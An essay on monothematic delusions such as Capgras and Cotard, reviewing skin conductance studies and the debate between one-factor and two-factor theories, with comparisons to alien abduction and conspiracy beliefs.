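# Monothematic Delusions and Narrow False Beliefs in Capable Minds

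## What monothematic delusions are and why they puzzle

A monothematic delusion is a false and usually bizarre belief about a single theme, in a person who may reason well about everything else. The best known is the Capgras delusion, the belief that a look-alike has replaced someone close. It is named after Joseph Capgras, the French psychiatrist who described it with Jean Reboul-Lachaux in 1923. Doctors have seen monothematic delusions after strokes and head injuries, and in dementia and schizophrenia. Since about 1990, psychologists and philosophers have also studied them to learn how people in general form and check their beliefs. This work bears on the wider question of whether a capable mind can keep one narrow false belief while the rest of its thinking stays sound. Language models now offer another way to study that question, because researchers have deliberately trained single false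 facts into them.

In a much-quoted case that Alexander, Stuss and Benson published in 1979, a man said after a head injury that look-alikes had replaced his wife and five children. According to the summary in *Delusional Belief* (Coltheart, Langdon and McKay, 2011), the injury had damaged his right temporal lobe and both frontal lobes, and he also believed that there were two versions of his house, in different places. In an interview excerpt that the educational website Neuroscientifically Challenged reprints in *Capgras delusion*, the examiner suggests that having two families is unusual, and the man replies, "It was unbelievable!" He agreed that the story was hard to believe but did not give it up.

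This man recognised that his claim was implausible but kept believing it, which makes his delusion harder to attribute to a general loss of judgement. He was not unusual in this. People with Capgras delusion often have no other major cognitive deficit, as Neuroscientifically Challenged notes, and can usually appreciate how ludicrous the belief looks to others.

The picture of one wrong belief in an otherwise intact mind fits some patients much better than others. In *Multiple Fregoli delusions after traumatic brain injury*, Feinberg, Eaton and colleagues tested a 61-year-old man who had begun to misidentify people after a head injury. They found significant deficits in his memory and executive functions, the abilities that plan and control thought, and his profile closely resembled that of earlier Capgras patients.

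### What counts as a delusion

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* gives the most quoted definition of a delusion. It defines a delusion as a false belief, based on an incorrect inference about external reality, that a person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The definition excludes beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith.

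Nearly every clause has drawn an objection. Coltheart and colleagues review the main ones, and the most surprising concerns the word "false". The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers pointed out that a delusion of jealousy remains a delusion even if the spouse is in fact unfaithful. We can recognize the delusion by how the belief relates to the person's evidence. Doctors can also mistake well-founded beliefs for delusions, as some at first did when Martha Mitchell, the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general, worried about corruption in the White House. Other delusions are hard to test. If a woman says an invisible agent controls her every movement, it is unclear what observation would count against her claim.

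The remaining clauses have similar problems. Someone may form a delusion without any inference, by taking a strange experience at face value. Some delusions, such as the belief that one's body contains a nuclear reactor, concern the inside of the body or the mind. Conviction can also vary, so that a patient affirms the belief at one time and doubts it at another.

A looser description works better. *Delusion* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) describes delusions as beliefs that people form on evidence that does not properly support them, and that resist evidence to the contrary. Many are bizarre, and many cause distress. Sullivan-Bissett does not claim that this description fits every delusion and nothing else. The psychiatrists' manual has moved partly in this direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), the fifth edition keeps the old wording in its glossary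 but elsewhere describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting ...", with no mention of falsity. Whether a delusion must be false makes no practical difference to the cases that matter most here, because the beliefs in those cases, such as the man's belief about his wife, are clearly false.

Sullivan-Bissett writes that most researchers agree on two features of belief: people form and revise beliefs on the basis of evidence, and beliefs lead people to act when combined with the right desires. Roe (2005), in *Cognitive neuropsychology and the psychological explanation of delusional belief*, adds that a belief enters into inferences with a person's other beliefs. For example, a woman believes that the last bus leaves at eleven because she has read the timetable, and she would change her mind if the company announced a new one. She infers that she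 must leave the party by half past ten, and she leaves then because she wants to get home. Many delusions do not fully fit this pattern, and philosophers dispute whether they are beliefs.

### One theme or many

A person with a monothematic delusion has one delusional belief, or a small set of them about one theme, while a person with polythematic delusions has several on unrelated themes. Coltheart and colleagues associate polythematic delusions particularly with schizophrenia and give two examples. The German judge Daniel Schreber was convinced that he had the plague, and also that divine forces were preparing him for a sexual union with God that would produce a new human race. The mathematician John Nash said at various times that he would become Emperor of Antarctica and that his real name was Johann von Nassau.

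A monothematic delusion can be quite mundane, like a groundless conviction that one's husband is having an affair. Theorists have concentrated on the bizarre kind, because there the distance between the belief and the evidence is greatest. Six of these delusions recur in the literature:

- Capgras delusion: a look-alike has taken the place of someone close, usually a spouse or another relative.
- Cotard delusion: one is dead, or does not exist.
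- Fregoli delusion: people one knows are following one about in disguise.
- Mirrored-self misidentification: the person in the mirror is a stranger who looks like oneself.
- Reduplicative paramnesia: a place, and sometimes a person, exists twice, so that a patient may take the hospital for a duplicate of one somewhere else.
- Somatoparaphrenia: one's own arm or leg belongs to someone else.

The labels overlap. The man in the 1979 case believed that substitutes had replaced his relatives, as in Capgras delusion, and that there was a second house, as in reduplicative paramnesia. One woman Roe mentions maintained both that her husband had died long ago and that he was a patient on her ward. Her claims duplicated a person and also contradicted each other.

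The content of a monothematic delusion can be oddly specific. A woman who had suffered a stroke in the right side of her brain believed that one particular cousin was following her in disguise. Coltheart (2014), in *From the internal lexicon to delusional belief*, recalls two men, patients of the neuropsychologist Nora Breen, who firmly believed that the man they saw in the mirror was a stranger who looked like them. Both were in the early stages of dementia, although nobody knew it at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with this delusion usually still understand that mirrors show reflections, but they fail to recognise their own face in the mirror.

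### Where these delusions occur, and how often

Delusions are common in several brain diseases. Coltheart and colleagues collect estimates that they affect 15 to 56 per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease, 29 to 54 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease and dementia, and 7 to 14 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease without dementia. Most delusions have familiar themes. In a World Health Organization study of 1,379 people in ten countries who were seeking help for the first time with signs of schizophrenia, the most common themes were persecution and the sense that ordinary events refer to oneself. About half the sample had these delusions.

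The bizarre monothematic delusions are much less common, and most of what doctors know about them comes from reports of single patients. Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, searched the medical records of a mental health service and found 34 people with Capgras delusion. An earlier search of a different provider's records had found 84. *Capgras syndrome* (1986), a review that also reports on 24 Capgras patients, concludes that the condition is uncommon rather than rare and that doctors probably often overlook it. That seems plausible, since a search of records can find only patients whose doctors asked about the belief and wrote down the answer.

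Brain injury can bring on such a delusion in someone with no psychiatric history. *OCD Symptoms and Capgras Syndrome in a 13-Year-Old Girl*, a case report from December 2025, describes a previously healthy girl who developed Capgras delusion after surgeons removed a large tumour from the right frontal region of her brain. Her mother reported uncharacteristic outbursts three weeks after the operation. The delay is typically longer after head injuries, months or even years, so some clinicians regard the injury as one more stress on a person already vulnerable to psychosis.

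Many of the reported injuries are in the right half of the brain, but the statistical evidence for this pattern is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. *Misidentification—reduplication and the right hemisphere* describes a 77-year-old woman who believed her reflection was another person identical to herself, and whose scan showed shrinkage on the right side of the brain. It also reviews 26 published Capgras cases with signs of brain dysfunction. Abnormalities were more frequent on the right than on the left, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

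### Two questions for any theory

Coltheart and colleagues divide the explanation of a delusion into two questions. The first is what brought the idea to mind. The second is why the person believes it when it is so bizarre and there is so much evidence against it.

Answering one of these questions leaves the other open. Suppose that a man with Capgras delusion no longer has the normal bodily response to his wife's face. That could explain why he thinks of an impostor, rather than thinking that he is dead or has someone else's arm. It would not explain why he keeps believing it when his wife, children and doctors all tell him otherwise. Suppose instead that he has lost some general ability to reject bad ideas. That would explain why he keeps the belief, but not why the idea of an impostor occurred to him in the first place.

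Some philosophers reverse the usual order and hold that the delusional belief comes first and then changes how the world looks to the person. They still have to answer both questions. If a man's wife seems strange to him because he already believes she is an impostor, they must explain how he came to believe it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

The question about acceptance also covers both why a person adopts an idea and why they keep it, and the answers may differ. The philosopher Philip Gerrans, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that it may be reasonable for a person with a very strange experience to form a delusional hypothesis, but not rational to maintain it once the counterevidence comes in. On that view, an explanation of how a delusion begins might not explain why it lasts for years. Theorists disagree most sharply over whether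 this persistence requires a further abnormality or whether a strange enough experience, combined with ordinary human reasoning, would be sufficient.

### Three senses in which a false belief can be local

When people describe monothematic delusions as local or isolated, they may mean that the belief has a narrow topic, a narrow cause or narrow effects.

The word "monothematic" means that the false beliefs concern a narrow topic. The man in the 1979 case had false beliefs about his home and family, whereas Schreber's ranged from his brain to the future of humanity.

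A belief has a narrow cause if whatever went wrong in the person's mind affects only that belief or one kind of information, such as the feeling that goes with a familiar face. A belief about a narrow topic need not have a narrow cause. Coltheart argues that every monothematic delusion has both a narrow cause and a broad one. A specific impairment, different for each delusion, supplies the idea, and a general impairment of belief evaluation, the same in all of them, keeps the person from rejecting it. He acknowledges an obvious difficulty with this account, which is that a general impairment should produce a variety of delusions, yet the patient has only one.

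A delusion has narrow effects if the person draws few conclusions from it and behaves much as before. Such a delusion is usually called circumscribed, while one that leads to other beliefs and actions is called elaborated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both with Capgras delusion. One man says that an impostor has replaced his wife but shows no concern for his missing wife and never looks for her. Another becomes convinced that the impostor has evil intentions and will harm him when the occasion arises. Coltheart and colleagues call delusions with few effects "encapsulated" and note that other patients have acted on theirs, sometimes with tragic consequences.

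A patient's failure to act on a delusion is weaker evidence than it seems that the delusion has narrow effects. Action depends on motives as well as beliefs, and Coltheart and colleagues remark that many deluded patients have disturbed emotions. A patient may also realise that acting on the belief could put him in hospital. In either case, the belief might be fully connected to the rest of his thinking and still produce no visible behaviour, so the inferences he draws from it are often better evidence of its effects than his actions.

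Delusions with a narrow topic tend to have narrow effects. Sullivan-Bissett calls this relationship very strong, although not exceptionless. LU, a patient McKay and Cipolotti described in 2007, had a delusion with a single theme but wider effects. She was adamant that she had died two weeks earlier, and she reasoned readily from that belief. She supposed that she might have died of the flu, and she was anxious to learn whether the hospital was heaven. Both thoughts are sensible given the premise. The man of 1979 is closer to the opposite pattern. He judged his own belief unbelievable, but neither the belief nor the judgement altered the other. It is harder to say how narrow the cause was in his case. His injury reached three lobes of his brain, but the size of a wound does not determine whether it disables a narrow function or a general one.

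## The abnormal experience behind each delusion

To find out which mental function fails in Capgras delusion, psychologists have tested how patients respond to faces. They usually explain the delusion as follows. A man recognises his wife's face, but his body does not produce the rise in arousal that normally accompanies the sight of someone familiar. This is what he would expect if she were a stranger who looked exactly like his wife. Theorists call the missing response the first factor in the delusion because it supplies the idea of an impostor.

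Coltheart and colleagues describe the last step as abductive inference, which is reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. The hypothesis does not have to be plausible. "This woman is not my wife" would explain the missing response, so it is a candidate for belief even though almost everything else the man knows counts against it.

### Two routes from a face

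Ellis and Young (1990) arrived at this explanation in *Accounting for Delusional Misidentifications* by comparing Capgras delusion with prosopagnosia, a loss of the ability to recognise faces that usually follows damage to the lower temporal lobe. People with prosopagnosia cannot tell whose face they are looking at, although they may know the same person by voice. Yet in some of them, a familiar face still produces a larger skin conductance response than a stranger's does. Researchers measure this response by applying a small voltage between electrodes on two fingers. Arousal pushes sweat up the ducts of the skin, even when no sweat is visible, and the sweat conducts electricity. The response peaks between one and five seconds after a face appears, according to a review by Ellis and Lewis (2001).

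In the 1980s the psychologist Russell Bauer explained the surviving response by proposing two routes through the brain, one that identifies a face and one that registers its emotional significance. In prosopagnosia, damage blocks identification but can leave the emotional route working. Ellis and Young suggested that the reverse happens in Capgras delusion, so they predicted that patients would recognise familiar faces but respond to them no more strongly than to strangers' faces. In an interview with The Psychologist, Young credited Ellis with the insight and said that in Capgras delusion you see your wife, but "she doesn't feel like your wife".

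Bauer had assigned the emotional route to the dorsal visual pathway, which runs through the upper part of the brain, and identification to the ventral pathway below it. Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, gave several reasons to doubt this. The dorsal pathway mainly carries information from peripheral vision, whereas we usually look straight at the people we talk to. It also lacks the ventral pathway's dense connections with the amygdala, a structure closely involved in emotional arousal. Hirstein and Ramachandran proposed instead that the ventral pathway recognises the face, and that in Capgras delusion an injury disrupts its link to the amygdala.

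Nora Breen and her colleagues proposed a similar model in 2000, in which the brain first recognises the face and then processes the person's identity and the emotional response in separate branches. Ellis and Lewis added a component that compares the response expected for a given person with the one that occurs. Some such comparison seems necessary, since we see strangers all day without responding emotionally and don't find it odd.

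The loss can be very selective. Ellis and Lewis report on BP, a psychiatric patient with Capgras delusion whose skin conductance response was no larger to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. BP also took two tests of unconscious recognition that measure response speed. In one such test, most people judge a famous name faster if they have just seen that person's face. BP performed normally on both, so faces still activated what she knew about the people.

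### What the skin conductance studies found

Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, tested the prediction by comparing five people with Capgras delusion with five middle-aged members of the public and five psychiatric patients on similar antipsychotic drugs. Both comparison groups had stronger autonomic responses to famous faces than to unknown ones. The Capgras patients did not, although they could recognise all the famous faces. Their responses to tones were normal in size and at first faded at the normal rate with repetition, so the problem did not extend to every kind of stimulus.

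Five patients is a small group, and published accounts disagree about the psychiatric controls. Coltheart and colleagues write that all the controls had delusions on other subjects, whereas Ellis and Lewis call them non-delusional. This matters because only a comparison with patients who have other delusions could show that the flat response accompanies Capgras delusion in particular.

Hirstein and Ramachandran tested one patient, DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. DS said that his father was a nice man who looked exactly like his father, and thought his real father might have hired the man to look after him. They showed DS photographs of his parents, his grandfather, himself, celebrities and strangers for two seconds each. Five of the six college students who served as controls responded significantly more to familiar faces. DS did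 not in any of three sessions over six weeks.

His averages were less consistent than that result suggests. In the first session, his mean response was 0.12 microsiemens to familiar faces and 0.03 to unfamiliar ones. The figures were 0.64 and 0.55 in the second session, and 0.46 and 0.72 in the third. Each session used only three to seven familiar photographs, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference, although two of the students showed a clear difference with just three. Hirstein and Ramachandran called their result highly tentative.

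Hirstein and Ramachandran ruled out some simpler explanations. DS correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person on 14 of 16 trials, while four controls made no errors. He could tell which emotions people in photographs were expressing, and he responded normally to loud noises. His parents reported that he never took them for impostors on the telephone. They inferred that the fault lay in the connection between vision and emotion. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the parents' account, and the experiment did not include voices.

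Other researchers have since measured responses to voices. *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices* (Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, 2001) describes a patient, HL, whose delusion appeared to concern voices. HL responded normally to familiar faces but weakly to famous voices, the reverse of what the telephone story implies about DS. *Catching the imposter in the brain* (2020) describes a man who believed his son was an impostor when he saw him but not when he only heard his voice, and who never doubted his daughter's identity. His daughter's face produced more physiological arousal than his son's. Their voices produced similar levels of arousal, both higher than for unfamiliar voices.

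The 1997 study used famous faces, but Capgras patients rarely believe that impostors have replaced celebrities. In *Far from the heart far from the eye*, Brighetti, Bonifacci and colleagues (2007) used the faces of family members and again found no difference in response between familiar and unfamiliar faces. Their patient, YY, who had no brain lesions, also spent less time than the controls looking at people's eyes, and longer looks at a relative's eyes went with larger responses (r = 0.77). The missing response may therefore depend partly on where a patient looks.

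*Implicit Recognition of Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces in Schizophrenia* (Ameller, Picard and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger study with three groups of 16: healthy people, people with schizophrenia and disorders of familiarity, and people with schizophrenia but no such disorders. Each participant saw ten personally familiar faces, ten famous ones and ten unknown ones, and only had to say whether each was male or female. The mean responses, in microsiemens, were as follows.

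| Group | Personally familiar | Famous | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 0.144 | 0.101 | 0.088 |
| Schizophrenia, no familiarity disorder | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| Schizophrenia with familiarity disorder | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.034 |

The first two groups responded more to people they knew than to strangers, and the third did not. This difference is the best evidence that the flat response is more than a general feature of schizophrenia. It is less direct evidence about Capgras delusion, because patients needed only one symptom to qualify for the third group, and that symptom could be finding strangers familiar rather than finding familiar people strange.

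If the response is also weak for famous faces, we need to explain why the delusion is restricted to relatives. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that people expect to feel warmth only when they see someone close to them, so they don't notice its absence when they see a postman. It is also possible that patients have wider problems than anyone has checked for. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* warns against assuming from relatives' anecdotes that only the recognition of loved ones is abnormal.

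### Other ideas about what is missing

DS also made mistakes that the missing response does not obviously explain. The experimenters showed him 30 photographs of one model and asked whether she was looking at him. When her eyes were 6.6 degrees off centre, he scored 39 per cent, while controls scored 99 per cent. At the eighth photograph he said that this was a different, older woman, and by the end he thought he had seen three women.

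Hirstein and Ramachandran concluded that the delusion may be part of a broader memory problem. Normally a person opens a mental "file" on someone new and adds to it each time they meet again. DS sometimes seemed to open a new file for someone he had already met, perhaps because the feeling of familiarity links one meeting to the next. This would also fit the case of the woman whom Capgras and Reboul-Lachaux described in 1923. According to Ellis and Lewis, she believed that doubles had replaced her husband 80 times.

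Wise (2012), in a doctoral thesis, proposes a delay instead of a missing emotion. On this account, the patient is slow to encode the face and classifies it as unknown, which conflicts with the person's identity when it comes to mind a moment later. Hirstein, in *The misidentification syndromes as mindreading disorders*, argues that the patient has lost a representation of the familiar person's mind, so the face and body appear without the expected personality. The skin conductance results are compatible with both proposals, since a patient might well respond more weakly to someone misclassified as unknown or whose personality seems absent.

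### Five kinds of replacement

Patients have claimed that an unfamiliar substitute has replaced a close relative, an acquaintance, the voice of someone they know, a pet or a personal possession. In *What is Capgras delusion?*, Coltheart and Davies (2022) propose treating all five as subtypes of Capgras delusion with a common first factor. Personally familiar things normally activate the sympathetic nervous system, which controls bodily arousal, much more than unfamiliar things do. Coltheart and Davies suggest that this difference is absent in all five cases, and that its absence prompts the idea of a replacement. They keep Coltheart's second factor, a general impairment that lets the idea become a belief.

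The missing response is only a prediction for patients who believe that a pet or possession has been replaced. *Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson's Disease* reports one such patient. Ellis and Lewis note that the delusion seldom affects faces and objects in the same patient. This is compatible with a shared first factor only if a patient can lose the response to one class of things and keep it for another, as HL lost it for voices but kept it for faces.

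### First factors for other delusions

Coltheart and colleagues extend the same reasoning to other monothematic delusions. For each one, they look for an impairment that would create a puzzling fact and ask whether the delusional idea, if true, would explain that fact. The quality of the evidence varies widely.

| Delusion | Proposed first factor | Idea it would suggest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
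| Capgras | Familiar faces cause no extra arousal | This is a stranger who looks like my wife | Moderate: several small studies agree |
| Mirrored-self misidentification | Poor face perception, or taking mirrors for windows | The person I see is someone else | Good, but from only two patients |
| Somatoparaphrenia | Paralysis of a limb | This arm belongs to someone else | The paralysis is certain, its role less so |
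| Cotard | Little arousal in response to anything | I am dead | Weak: mostly conjecture |
| Fregoli | Strangers' faces cause too much arousal | These people are acquaintances in disguise | Weak: mostly conjecture |

The evidence on mirrored-self misidentification comes from Breen's two patients, FE and TH, who showed different impairments on testing. FE had trouble perceiving faces, so the face he saw in the mirror would not have matched his memory of his own. TH treated mirrors as windows. When an examiner held an object over his shoulder so that he could see it only in the mirror, he repeatedly tried to reach into or around the glass instead of reaching back. To someone who takes a mirror for a window, his reflection would look like another man standing on the other side. The two cases show that different first factors can lead to the same belief.

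In somatoparaphrenia, by contrast, one impairment can lead to different beliefs. Some patients with a paralysed left arm say it belongs to someone else, while others insist it is their own and works normally. Coltheart and colleagues suggest that patients who disown the arm can still feel that it has not moved. Those who deny the paralysis may lack this feeling, and so have no direct evidence that the arm stayed still.

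The proposals for Cotard and Fregoli delusions come from a 1998 book by Ramachandran and Sandra Blakeslee. Coltheart and colleagues call both largely speculative, but they are easy to test. The Cotard proposal would be false if patients sweated normally at arousing stimuli, and the Fregoli proposal would be false if patients responded to strangers' faces as weakly as other people do. Results from Ameller and colleagues already give some reason to doubt the Fregoli proposal. Half of the patients in their third group reported finding strangers familiar, yet the group's mean response to unknown faces was lower than that of the healthy controls. The researchers did not analyse those patients separately, so a strong response in a few of them might not show in the group's mean.

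### A felt experience or an unconscious signal

People do not normally notice their own skin conductance, so a flat recording does not show whether a Capgras patient feels that something is wrong or whether the brain registers the mismatch unconsciously. Many writers assume that the patient feels something. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015), for example, describes the first factor as an abnormal experience that is both perceptual and emotional. Coltheart has argued instead that the missing response and the inference from it are both unconscious, and that the belief is the first thing the patient is aware of.

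Hirstein and Ramachandran ask why DS did not simply think that the man was his father but that he no longer felt any warmth towards him. The unconscious version makes this easier to explain. Someone who noticed a loss of warmth could easily put it down to his own injury or mood. But if DS never noticed the loss, and the thought that this was not his father just came to him, he had no feeling to explain in that way.

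Patients do talk as if they experience something. Gerrans observes that they report a mismatch between how a person looks and who the person is. Ellis and Lewis mention a teacher who believed his wife had died in a car crash and was uncomfortable with the woman living with him. DS, however, seemed quite content with his impostor. Patients' remarks are also hard to interpret, because anyone who already believes he is living with an impostor is likely to describe her as strange.

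Garry Young takes an intermediate position in *Amending the revisionist model*. He accepts that the inference is unconscious but denies that it produces a finished belief. He proposes that a thought about an impostor enters consciousness together with a strange experience, and that the patient comes to believe the thought afterwards. The experience could therefore make the thought more convincing.

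Theorists who accept that a conscious experience lies behind the Capgras delusion still disagree about how much it contains. On explanationist accounts, the experience is fairly thin, perhaps just a lack of warmth, and the patient infers that an impostor must be responsible. On endorsement accounts, the patient's wife looks to him like someone else, and he believes what he seems to see. A richer experience leaves the patient less to infer. Ratcliffe, in *The phenomenological role of affect in the capgras delusion*, argues that most theorists describe the experience too thinly, because feeling related to people is part of how we sense who they are. He adds that it remains unclear what the experience consists of.

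### The view that the belief comes first

*A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* calls Ellis and Young's theory the classic bottom-up account because it runs from an abnormal response up to a belief. The philosopher John Campbell defended the reverse order in *Rationality, Meaning, and the Analysis of Delusion* (2001), placing the original disturbance among the patient's fundamental beliefs. Campbell compares the delusion to propositions Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed, such as "the Earth has existed for many years", which we do not normally test because we take them for granted when we test anything else. A patient who treated "my wife has been replaced" this way would have no reason to look for proof.

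The best argument for this view starts with the point that a lack of warmth towards one's wife is not an experience of her being someone else. People whose feelings for a spouse fade do not usually conclude that they are living with a double. A man who had somehow become convinced that his wife was an impostor would also presumably stop warming to her, so the flat skin conductance response could be a result of the belief.

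Some of the evidence fits this. All the Capgras patients in the studies above already had the delusion when researchers tested them, so the recordings cannot show which came first. YY tended to look less at people's eyes, which suggests one way suspicion might weaken the response. The man who doubted only his son responded differently to his son's face than to his daughter's, as one would expect if the belief caused the difference.

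Famous faces are harder for Campbell's view to explain. The five patients in the 1997 study responded weakly to celebrities they recognised correctly, and a belief about one's wife gives no obvious reason for that. Some people with frontal brain damage also lack the response but have no delusion, so the response can be absent without the belief. In a 2004 reply to Campbell, Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie addressed the gap between experience and belief by defending an endorsement account. If the patient's experience already presents the woman as someone other than his wife, the gap is much smaller. The comparison with Wittgenstein's examples is also strained, because those propositions support much of what we believe, whereas a Capgras patient can often see how absurd his claim sounds and leave most of his other beliefs unchanged.

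DS's father carried out an informal experiment that bears on the same point. He walked into his son's room and announced that he was the real father and had sent the impostor who had been living there away to China. DS accepted this for a time and told the researchers that the other man had gone. His father said privately that DS had accepted him intellectually but not yet emotionally. A week later, DS was saying that the impostor had come back. If the belief had been causing the coldness, one might expect the coldness to have lifted when the belief changed.

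## The view that the experience is enough

If the abnormal experience comes before the delusion, it may be the only thing wrong with the patient. The psychologist Brendan Maher proposed this in 1974, and philosophers now call it the one-factor theory. The rival two-factor theory adds a fault in how the patient forms or evaluates beliefs.

In the abstract to the French edition of his paper, *Pensée délirante et désordre perceptif* (2020), Maher claims that nobody has shown that deluded people reason differently from anyone else. He also claims that a delusion is the patient's attempt to explain a puzzling conscious experience. A disorder of the nervous system, weak input from the senses, or trouble focusing attention might cause the experience.

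Maher thought that the brain keeps comparing what it perceives with what it expected, and produces a vague feeling of significance when the two differ. The person then looks for a cause. *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion* (Nie, 2023), a critique of the theory, retells one of Maher's examples. The day after Maher shaved off his beard, a colleague noticed that something about him had changed, but wrongly decided that he was wearing a different kind of tie. On Maher's account, a Capgras patient also looks for a cause, but the feeling that starts the search is a false alarm.

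*The clinical significance of anomalous experience in the explanation of monothematic delusions* (Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett, 2021) describes an experiment that Maher relied on. In 1963 the psychologist Torsten Nielsen had people move a hand while watching what seemed to be that hand. In some trials, the hand they saw moved differently. Only two of the 28 participants guessed that an artificial hand was involved. Others suggested that magnetism had moved their hand, or that someone had hypnotised them. So healthy people can come up with very strange explanations after a brief odd experience. But suggesting an explanation during a puzzling trial is very different from holding a belief for years while one's family contradicts it.

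Maher explained that persistence as ordinary human stubbornness. To give up the delusion, patients would have to trust other people's senses over their own. Scientists also cling to their theories when colleagues have better ones, and a patient who has made sense of a frightening experience may be just as reluctant to start again.

### What counts as a factor

Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett use the word "factor" for an abnormality that distinguishes people with delusions from people without them and helps to explain the delusion. Every delusion also has many causes that are not factors, such as the oxygen in the patient's surroundings (Sullivan-Bissett, 2020, *Unimpaired Abduction to Alien Abduction*). A suspicious temperament is not a factor either, if plenty of people without delusions share it. One-factor theorists can therefore accept that the patient's style of reasoning contributes to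 the delusion. They deny only that it must fall outside the normal human range.

This protects the theory from the common objection that some people seem to have the experience without the delusion. Maher replied that their experiences were probably weaker or briefer. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett don't need that reply, because if healthy people differ in how they respond to a strange experience, two people could have the same experience and only one become deluded.

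Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett give two reasons why the deluded person's response might be normal. The first is that it might be reasonable. A man whose wife suddenly feels like a stranger can conclude that she has changed or that he has, and either conclusion would upset much of what he believes. His senses seem to work well with everyone else, so a brain fault that affects only how he experiences his wife would also be surprising. Patients have often not seen the relative for a while before the delusion begins, so they need not believe that the relative was replaced in front of them. This argument is more convincing for the first days of a delusion than for later years, when the patient has heard the medical explanation many times.

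The response might also be irrational in an ordinary way. Maher noted that many healthy people believe in the Bermuda Triangle or in bending spoons by mental power. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett propose that reasoning is abnormal only if it resists correction much more than we would expect of people in general who had similar experiences. Some patients do respond to argument. LU, who believed she had died, gave up the belief when someone pointed out that she could move and that the dead people she had seen could not. MF, a man with Capgras delusion, accepted his wife again after he couldn't explain why an impostor would be wearing their wedding ring, inscribed with his wife's initials. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett accept that argument often fails, and we can't infer from a few successes how often it works.

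### People who believe that aliens abducted them

Sullivan-Bissett's main example of a bizarre belief that doesn't involve faulty reasoning is the belief that one has been abducted by aliens. Estimates of how many people hold it range from several thousand worldwide to 3.7 million in the United States. Many of these people describe medical experiments aboard a spaceship.

Psychologists usually trace these beliefs to sleep paralysis. The brain blocks movement during dreaming sleep, and sometimes a person wakes before the block has lifted. About 30 per cent of people have experienced this, although estimates range from 5 to 60 per cent. About three quarters of them also hallucinate. They may sense an intruder, feel a weight on the chest or seem to float. The psychologists Richard McNally and Susan Clancy studied a woman who woke up paralysed, felt herself rising above the bed and saw three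 beings standing at the foot of it.

Most people haven't heard of sleep paralysis, so those who experience it look for another explanation. In a typical case, the person reads about similar experiences, finds a therapist who endorses the abduction story and tries to recover memories under hypnosis. The spaceship and the experiments often enter the story only at this stage. But the starting point is fairly consistent. In a study of eleven people who believed aliens had abducted them, all first suspected an abduction after waking up paralysed and terrified, with a sense that someone was there.

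Abductees appear sincere. When researchers played them recordings of their own accounts, their bodies reacted more strongly than those of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder do to accounts of their traumas. Yet studies have found no convincing evidence that serious mental illness is more common among abductees than in the general population. They score higher than other people on tests of magical thinking and of absorption in imaginative experiences, and many already hold New Age beliefs, for example in astral projection. But many people who have never suspected they were abducted share these traits.

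Sullivan-Bissett concludes that the experience and these ordinary traits are enough to explain the belief. Coltheart agrees that abductees lack the brain damage that he thinks causes other delusions, but suggests that their New Age outlook could be the second factor. Sullivan-Bissett objects that a second factor could then be either a deficit caused by brain damage or just a common way of thinking. The objection is fair, because if a common outlook can be a second factor, the two theories differ only in what they call that outlook.

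The same explanation is harder to apply to Capgras delusion. Many people with monothematic delusions have damage to the right lateral prefrontal cortex, an area that may help to evaluate beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett replies that brain damage does not prove abnormal reasoning, because someone with a damaged brain may still reason within the normal range. That is true, but damage in that area makes a reasoning fault more likely, and the cases of abductees are not evidence against this because abductees don't have the damage.

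Background beliefs differ as well. Someone with New Age beliefs may already consider alien abduction quite likely, whereas few people expect an impostor to replace their wife. Sullivan-Bissett answers that different ordinary traits could contribute in each case. If so, someone still has to identify the trait that matters in Capgras delusion.

An abduction belief also faces less opposition, because it concerns a past night and nobody can easily prove that nothing happened. A man with Capgras delusion sees his wife every day, and everyone he knows contradicts him. The abduction cases are therefore good evidence that ordinary reasoning can turn a strange experience into a bizarre belief, but weaker evidence that it can sustain that belief against daily contradiction.

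### The comparison with conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs survive constant contradiction, and they are common. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett cite a 2013 poll in which 63 per cent of registered American voters accepted at least one conspiracy theory. In *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024) ask why researchers treat delusions as pathological but conspiracy beliefs as normal, when both can be bizarre and both resist evidence.

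They argue that a belief is pathological only if the processes that formed or evaluated it malfunctioned in an abnormal way, which excludes everyday slips such as miscounting. The damage behind a Capgras patient's experience does not meet this standard, because it affects the input to those processes, not the processes themselves. Some people who have the same experience conclude, correctly, that they are ill. If a faulty experience made every belief based on it pathological, that conclusion would be pathological too.

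Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett find no good evidence that the reasoning behind delusions is more abnormal than the reasoning behind conspiracy beliefs. Researchers explain conspiracy beliefs by common tendencies, such as seeing intention behind accidents, expecting big events to have big causes and wanting to know something that other people don't. Patients can often tell how implausible their beliefs are, and some eventually abandon them, which would be odd if they had lost the ability to evaluate beliefs.

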